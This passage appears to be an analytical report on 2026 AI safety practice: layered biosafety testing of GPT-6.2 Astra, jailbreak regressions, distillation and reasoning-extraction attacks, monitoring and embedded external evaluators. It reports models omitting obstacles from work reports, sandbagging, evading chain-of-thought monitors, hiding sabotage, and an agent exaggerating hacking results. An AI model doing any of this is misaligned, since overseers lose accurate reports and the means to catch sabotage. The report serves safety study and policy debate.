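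OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own way to stop a run. Under OpenAI's monitoring targets, raising and checking an alert could take up to an hour before anyone gives the order.

thezvi was unsure that safety cases would be enough, but thought that OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully carried out what it had described. A safety case also depends on the tests behind it, and outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how much those tests can miss if they examine only the finished product.

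### One model in several configurations

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to draw out the model's full ability but chose its own methods. It also reviewed its work against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments.

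SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards. Another had the model's own refusals but no biological classifiers. The production versions had both. SecureBio could therefore attribute a difference between two versions to the safeguards that one of them lacked.

The differences were clearest on Advanced Screening Evasion, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can get past DNA order screening. Companies that make DNA to order use this screening to check for dangerous sequences.

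| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological safeguards | What the version shows | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree (never released) | None | What the model is able to do | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early | The model's own refusals | How much the model refuses by itself | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated | The model's own refusals | The same, after OpenAI's change | 100% |
| Production (three versions) | Refusals and classifiers | What a user would encounter | 100% |

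With their classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this benchmark. The early GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the benchmark and the railfree GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%, so ability had hardly changed between the two models. If the early version had matched the railfree one on the requests it did not refuse, it would have scored about 68% (0.979 × 0.698).

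That figure may overstate the direct danger because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help. SecureBio warned that a person could still apply such help to a harmful sequence.

The other biology results showed no sign of a large gain in ability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the early version scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio excluded refused questions from these scores, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

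### Why the inner layer matters

Every production version refused every request in the screening benchmark before and after OpenAI's change. A tester with access only to the finished product would have recorded a 100% refusal rate each time and had no reason to suspect that the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals.

The weakness would have become visible when the classifiers failed or were absent. SecureBio gives an example of each: a jailbreak that gets past them, and a customer for whom OpenAI has switched them off under trusted access. For example, if the classifiers missed 20 of 1,000 disguised requests and the model itself refused 2.1% of those, nearly all 20 would succeed. With a 90% refusal rate, only two would. When the classifiers are off for a customer, the model's refusals are the main thing left to block an answer, whether the customer or a thief is using the account.

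OpenAI supplied the updated version within a week of the preliminary findings, so SecureBio could check it before launch. This is an improvement on the release of ChatGPT agent in 2025, when OpenAI did not wait for UK AISI to test the final safeguards.

SecureBio measured the fault and the repair with the same benchmark, which makes the repair harder to judge than the fault. The updated model may have learned a general rule about dangerous biology or just to recognise this kind of request, and either would produce a score of 100%. New tasks from neighbouring areas, written after the repair and kept from OpenAI until the test, would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

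A perfect score does not rule out rare failures, and the unsuccessful bounty attacks did not rule them out for Fable 5 either. A person who disguises a request well enough to get past the classifiers may also get past the new refusals.

The score also doesn't measure whether the updated model refuses more harmless questions. SecureBio covers this with another benchmark, BioTIER, which tests both whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and whether it answers harmless ones. A developer fixing a refusal problem under time pressure can easily reach 100% by making the model refuse everything that resembles the failed test, so the two measurements need to be read together.

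### Weaker resistance to jailbreaks, and tighter access

OpenAI's own testing also found weaker refusals. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes at length, reports that both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol became less resistant to jailbreaks during development. OpenAI responded by adjusting the threshold at which the models refuse high-risk requests.

A stricter boundary can compensate for weaker resistance to jailbreaks because the model starts from a more cautious position, but it does not remove the weakness. thezvi credited OpenAI with reporting the regression plainly but considered it only partly mitigated. Robustness also does not accumulate from one model to the next. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, and lost some of that gain within one release.

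GPT-6.2 Astra inherited GPT-6 Astra's classifiers, monitors and trusted access programme, but at launch OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. The permission covers a specific field and use, and OpenAI still monitors these customers and restricts the most dangerous help.

Defenders could be considerably worse off, since the ordinary GPT-6 Astra completed almost none of the exploit-writing tasks that its Daybreak Blue version could do. If the gap is similar for GPT-6.2 Astra, a security researcher with Blue approval but not Red may get more exploit writing done with the older model.

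Outside tests do not clearly show that GPT-6.2 Astra is much more dangerous in cybersecurity. UK AISI placed it among the most capable models, but Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi judged from all the results that the gain was moderate. The case for tighter access therefore seems to depend at least as much on the model's weaker jailbreak resistance as on new hacking skill.

### Protection against copying

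Restrictions on access lose much of their value if someone can copy the model's abilities through an ordinary account. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling someone else's without permission is called adversarial distillation. The student may gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of a student that learns cyber skills and then helps with attacks the teacher would have refused.

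OpenAI therefore treats protection against copying as a safety measure and says it has brought this protection closer to its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 already blocked distillation. The classifiers, account bans and API limits work much as they do elsewhere, but the individual outputs they protect can be harmless. A student model trained on thousands of ordinary answers about repairing software may also become better at attacking it.

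OpenAI pays particular attention to the model's chain of thought, most of which it hides from users. Raw reasoning includes abandoned approaches and corrections, which makes it better training data than a finished answer. In July 2026 OpenAI found a large campaign to extract this reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted this group by 28 July. It attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

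OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's defences with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that OpenAI used six attacking models and pursued two goals.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
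| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The rates are average shares of attacks that succeeded. If they applied to July's 16,000 requests, the attackers would have recovered hidden reasoning about 8,640 times at the old rate of 54.0% and 32 times at 0.2%. The number of successes matters more for distillation than for a weapon or a break-in, where one may be enough. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the attacker collects.

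OpenAI ran the test itself, and its attackers could find only the weaknesses they looked for. A recent case shows that fixing one weakness can leave a related one open. OpenAI had added protections in August after academic researchers extracted hidden reasoning from its models and those of Anthropic and Google. The security firm Xint then found a way to extract reasoning that the new protections did not cover. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

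Hiding the reasoning also does not stop anyone from training on the answers. To test how much difference hiding it makes, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained on the exact reasoning, and the other on what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually performed better. After further reinforcement learning, it kept its lead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested. With less, the other copy did better.

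OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber skills. The result supports a modest version of that claim, because the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% measures how well OpenAI hides the reasoning, and someone copying a model can use other things too.

People also disagree about how much copying takes place and whether developers should try to stop it. The researchers whose work led to the August repairs found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 sometimes continued reasoning from Claude and GPT models in strikingly similar words. They cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation as an important part of open-source development and argued that restricting it would disadvantage the United States.

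OpenAI has a commercial interest in preventing cheaper copies of its model, which is a reason to examine its claims carefully. Its safety argument still holds if the copied skill is dangerous and the model that learns it lacks safeguards. The argument is weaker for the many ordinary abilities that the same defences protect.

### The first release at High for self-improvement

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. No model OpenAI had previously released to customers had reached that level.

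The rating draws on five tests of research work. In one, the model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments to find out why they failed. In another, it writes a small program that must run faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and give the same output. The other three involve training a small language model more quickly, improving an existing one within a fixed budget, and building models for data competitions. thezvi called the gain in training speed a huge jump. He thought the tests were too few to give a good picture alone, but sufficient when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

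Most of the danger at this threshold arises inside OpenAI, where the model can work on its own successors. OpenAI describes how a model could corrupt research by altering the code or results of an evaluation, producing unsuitable training data, introducing flaws into research software or misleading staff about an experiment. Such actions might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, yet weaken the safeguards of later models. OpenAI also describes how research agents could obtain passwords or model weights and act without authorisation.

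Refusals and customer vetting do little against either danger. OpenAI instead expanded its misalignment monitoring and strengthened the containment of internal training and evaluation. thezvi praised the company for acknowledging the rating and taking these steps, but did not expect them to be enough if the stakes were highest.

In a result that bears directly on the first danger, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. For example, an agent might fail to run a requested check and not mention this in its summary. A researcher who relies on that summary could then accept a flawed result, even if the omission was not meant to deceive.

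Misleading reports were also one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The problem may be much smaller in GPT-6.2, but comparing the two models would require their scores on the same tests and the level OpenAI considers acceptable.

### When the model can recognise a test

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. Outside assessors disagreed about its biological ability. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

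thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, whether or not it did so deliberately. The assessments may also disagree because they measured different skills. A model can improve at answering hard questions about viruses and remain poor at inventing a plan.

SecureBio's evidence of the original fault is stronger than its evidence of the repair, because evaluation awareness could help explain the later refusal rate of 100% but probably not the early rate of 2.1%. A model that recognised a safety test and changed its behaviour to appear safe would have refused the requests.

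OpenAI's safety framework offers little guidance on what to do about a model that underperforms on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among its research categories, which cover possible sources of severe harm that do not yet meet the criteria for formal thresholds. Unlike a High or Critical rating, evidence of sandbagging does not by itself trigger a required set of safeguards.

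GPT-6.2 Astra's written reasoning could help reveal sandbagging, but in some tests the model evaded chain-of-thought monitors better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra could already underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes hide sabotage when testers pushed it to. At GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI stressed that it had found this mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

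thezvi accepts that monitors which read both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He argues, however, that OpenAI has no evident plan to reverse the trend, and expects monitoring of the chain of thought to have little value soon in the cases that matter most. OpenAI's distinction is reasonable, since a model that can evade a monitor on instruction may never try to do so in ordinary work. But the company needs the monitor for the occasions when alignment fails, and those are when a model might use this ability.

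InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, by the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before a model exceeds an agreed capability limit. OpenAI suggests basing the criteria for the first limit on how well people can monitor the model, a property that had declined in some of its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

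The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, because they come from the company's internal code.

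## What public safety reports leave out

Most of what the public knows about heightened safeguards comes from system cards and risk reports, which developers write about their own models. These documents describe the safeguards a developer uses, the tests it chose to report and how the model scored. It is harder for readers to find out how close a decision was, or what the developer knew and left out. In 2026, METR read some of Anthropic's private evidence and published what it could about how that evidence differed from the public reports.

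### A public report and its private version

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A doubling is part of the company's threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

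The public wording said only that the figure was less than two. It was actually 1.97, but a reader could just as well imagine 1.3, which would leave much more room below the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

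According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

An earlier review shows that a report can reach a sound conclusion by a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had based the claim partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that its argument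 left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence gathered after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Scores that do not describe the product

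Many scores in system cards measure the model without the safeguards used in deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran its main benchmark of difficult conversations with system-level safeguards switched off. It built the benchmark from cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A 3% failure rate on such a test would not mean that 3% of dangerous requests to ChatGPT succeed, because the prompts are unusually hard and classifiers would still check the answers.

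Comparing scores over time is also risky. OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test sets, and says that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. Even within one card, the figure for an older model may come from a later version than the one OpenAI tested at launch. OpenAI also stopped reporting two tests of prompt injection because recent models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Retiring such tests is sensible, but readers would then not know if a later model did worse on them.

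Comparing companies is even harder because they use different criteria for jailbreaks. In its bounty for the rebuilt classifiers, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions in enough detail. For Astra's outside testers, OpenAI asked whether a jailbreak unlocked material that OpenAI's policies prohibit. A company that reports zero jailbreaks under one rule could have several under the other. *Evaluation Cards*, a study of 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, found systematic gaps in how the field reports tests. Its introduction describes incompatible formats and a lack of information that readers need to interpret a score.

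Cards also change after people have read them. OpenAI's change log for Astra has six entries from the four weeks after launch. On 9 September the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also removed a comparison chart that it thought could confuse readers. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Anyone who relied on the launch-day version missed these changes, though a dated log at least makes them visible. thezvi noticed that OpenAI had softened its wording about AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on the day of release.

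Developers can also change the safety policies against which readers judge a card. *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure how often developers do this without disclosing it.

Evaluation awareness affects what all the scores mean. In the revised Astra card, OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. OpenAI's figures are closer to a minimum because it can count only what the model writes down.

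### When testers find nothing

A system card may report that testers tried many times to defeat a safeguard and never succeeded. The number of attempts can be used to estimate the highest failure rate consistent with that result.

If each attempt independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask for the largest p at which so clean a result would still happen 5% of the time:

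(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/300, or 1%. They would need 3,000 failures to lower that limit to 0.1%.

At a 1% rate, an attacker who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. If testers find nothing in T hours, the rate could still be as high as 3/T successes per hour. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past safeguards like those of Claude Fable 5 and did not succeed. With no other evidence, that result is compatible with an average of one success about every seven hours (20/3 ≈ 6.7).

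These limits hold only if the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose ten testers make 30 attempts each, and each tester varies a single idea that either works or doesn't. The 300 attempts then contain about as much information as ten independent ones. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives a limit of 26% instead of 1%, so as many as a quarter of such testers might have an idea that works.

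The limits also apply only to attackers like those who took part. Tests by ten people working in English, for example, reveal little about attacks in other languages. Four private firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but the number of attempts is missing, so even the simplest version of the calculation is impossible.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A safeguard can work as designed and still not protect against a different danger. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, its coding agent, for espionage. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

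Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

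By then Anthropic had been using its ASL-3 protections for about four months. Their classifiers were built to block help with biological weapons, and the company's policy at the time had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks. The classifiers' high scores on biology prompts therefore didn't measure how hard it would be to misuse Claude for hacking. Monitoring uncovered the hacking campaign, but some of the intrusions had succeeded.

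Security researchers complained that Anthropic's account also lacked technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations could have used to check whether they had been targets.

A detailed case like this does not show how common misuse is, and neither would a count of banned accounts alone. If a developer bans 100 accounts for serious misuse, the total number of such accounts is 200 if it catches half of them, but 2,000 if it catches one in twenty. Readers would also need an estimate of the share that monitoring misses, which the developer could get by planting realistic test accounts, for example, and the usual time between an account's first harmful request and its ban.

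Developers can publish counts without giving attackers much help. For example, OpenAI published the numbers of requests and users in the July campaign to copy its models' reasoning. Counts of incidents caused by models have sometimes come from outside the developer. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, and the figure's meaning depends on how the state decided which incidents to include.

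### Independent comparisons

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests of chemical and biological capability. The standard covers what a test measures, how staff ran it and how the result affected the developer's decision. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

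In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), Reed and two co-authors used the standard to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these for being among the most detailed reports published in spring 2025. Each contained useful details missing from the other two, but all three were weak on examples of the test questions and on the conditions under which staff tried to draw out the model's full ability.

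Risk is hard to judge when a report leaves out how the model was tested. A low score could mean that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or that staff gave it too little time, no tools or poor instructions. Example questions would help readers judge whether a test is relevant, though some questions about weapons are too sensitive to publish.

The standard measures how completely a developer reports its tests, not how well its safeguards work. A developer with poor safeguards could still meet it in full.

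The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts use public material and companies' survey answers to assess each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. A single letter is easy to understand, but it combines such different areas that a company can improve its grade by publishing more without making any model harder to misuse.

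### What Meta and xAI publish

Meta and xAI have both published frontier safety policies, according to METR, but their reports on particular models have been thinner than those of the three developers at the centre of these cases, at least in 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August, about six weeks after launch. The card gave scores on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests and mentioned filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published its Claude 4 card, which runs to more than 100 pages, on the day of release.

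When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had tested whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but the model card listed no scores from those tests. Because Meta let people download the weights, people can run the models without filters. Tests of the models alone therefore reflect what an attacker would face more closely than similar tests of ChatGPT or Claude.

A short or late report gives outsiders fewer claims to test before people start using the model, though it does not prove that the developer neglected its safeguards.

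### Developers' reasons for secrecy

In biology, developers worry that publishing too much would help attackers. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, warns of information hazards, where the published details are useful to an attacker, and attention hazards, where a report gives someone the idea of using AI for a weapon. It therefore proposes three tiers of reporting, with only some of the information going to the general public.

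Government institutes accept part of this argument. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart argues for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive test material and insights about jailbreaks. Another reason Canada's institute gives for withholding material is that future models may train on published questions and then score well because they have already seen them.

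Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity as another reason for withholding information, for example about computing and training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's assessment on similar grounds. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the acceleration in AI development could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger that concerned METR.

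His argument is reasonable for research methods but weaker for totals and ranges, since a rival would learn little about how to train a model from knowing whether a figure was "less than two" or "roughly two". The company also had a financial interest in how the public saw its progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was preparing to offer its shares to the public that month. The danger of helping attackers likewise justifies hiding a working jailbreak or a list of missed biology questions, but hardly justifies hiding how many attempts testers made or what result would have delayed the release.

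Developers also want outside testing to fit their release schedules. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends choosing when to bring in assessors, and how deeply they should test, according to what is most likely to be useful for the model, setting and risk. It distinguishes between assessors who check how the developer ran its own tests and those who apply independent methods. Checking the developer's work takes less time but is more likely to miss the same problems the developer missed. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first receiving GPT-6.2 Astra. It found a serious fault in that time but had one week to examine the repair.

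### Rules for outside assessments

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an outside assessment. When an assessor reviews its own work against the standard, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra, readers can see what access it had and who controlled publication, but they do not gain access to the evidence.

SecureBio's own principles, which it applies alongside the standard, do not allow developers to redact results to hide poor performance. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on those tasks with its results on the others. A model that does much better on the tasks that have circulated may have learned them in training.

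METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether the published reasons for them held up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes material available from a previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Public readers cannot repeat that work, but they can learn whether an independent reviewer thought the redactions were justified.

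### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access closer to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can mislead testers who see only the model's answers.

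Testers with deeper access found new vulnerabilities during two three-week exercises. In one, METR staff attacked parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring system. In the other, which METR reported on in October, METR and Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI.

Leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun doing so with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

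Anthropic planned three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio) | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Readers have the least protection in the lowest tier, where Anthropic must approve the release of findings and they may never hear of one it withholds. In the higher tiers, Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices. CNA also reported outside experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. NDTV reported that METR takes no payment for its work and relies on donations, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its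 next assignment may still have a reason to avoid antagonising it.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
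| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

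thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they did not meet Sam Altman's pledge to provide employee-level access. He pointed out that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Nor would a reader of their reports learn, for instance, whether the company kept to its targets for answering monitoring alerts.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI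 formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules protect OpenAI against rumours, but they may discourage employees from reporting things that managers would prefer to hide.

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees who had been involved in outside work on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators. He called the September pledge an overpromise that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo has negotiated the right to tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

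Wider access increases the risk of theft, because each outside organisation that holds confidential material is another target. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models already open to the public, and had later probed its systems. It believed that they had obtained nothing sensitive. This risk is an argument for keeping evaluators on the developer's own computers, as Anthropic does with METR.

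### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some voluntary reporting mandatory. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

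The law lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe and explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That text would help an investigator compare what a company knew with what it published. The law does not require an independent audit, and a developer can comply without disclosing how many times its red-teamers tried and failed.

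SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and creates a state office to oversee them. Incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence on real use, but the public will see only what the authorities choose to release.

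The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on outside testing. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter generally calls for independent external evaluation of the most capable models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

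Signatories send a full report on each such model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive details from it. An official could therefore see that a measurement came within a few hundredths of a threshold, while the public reads only that the model stayed below it.
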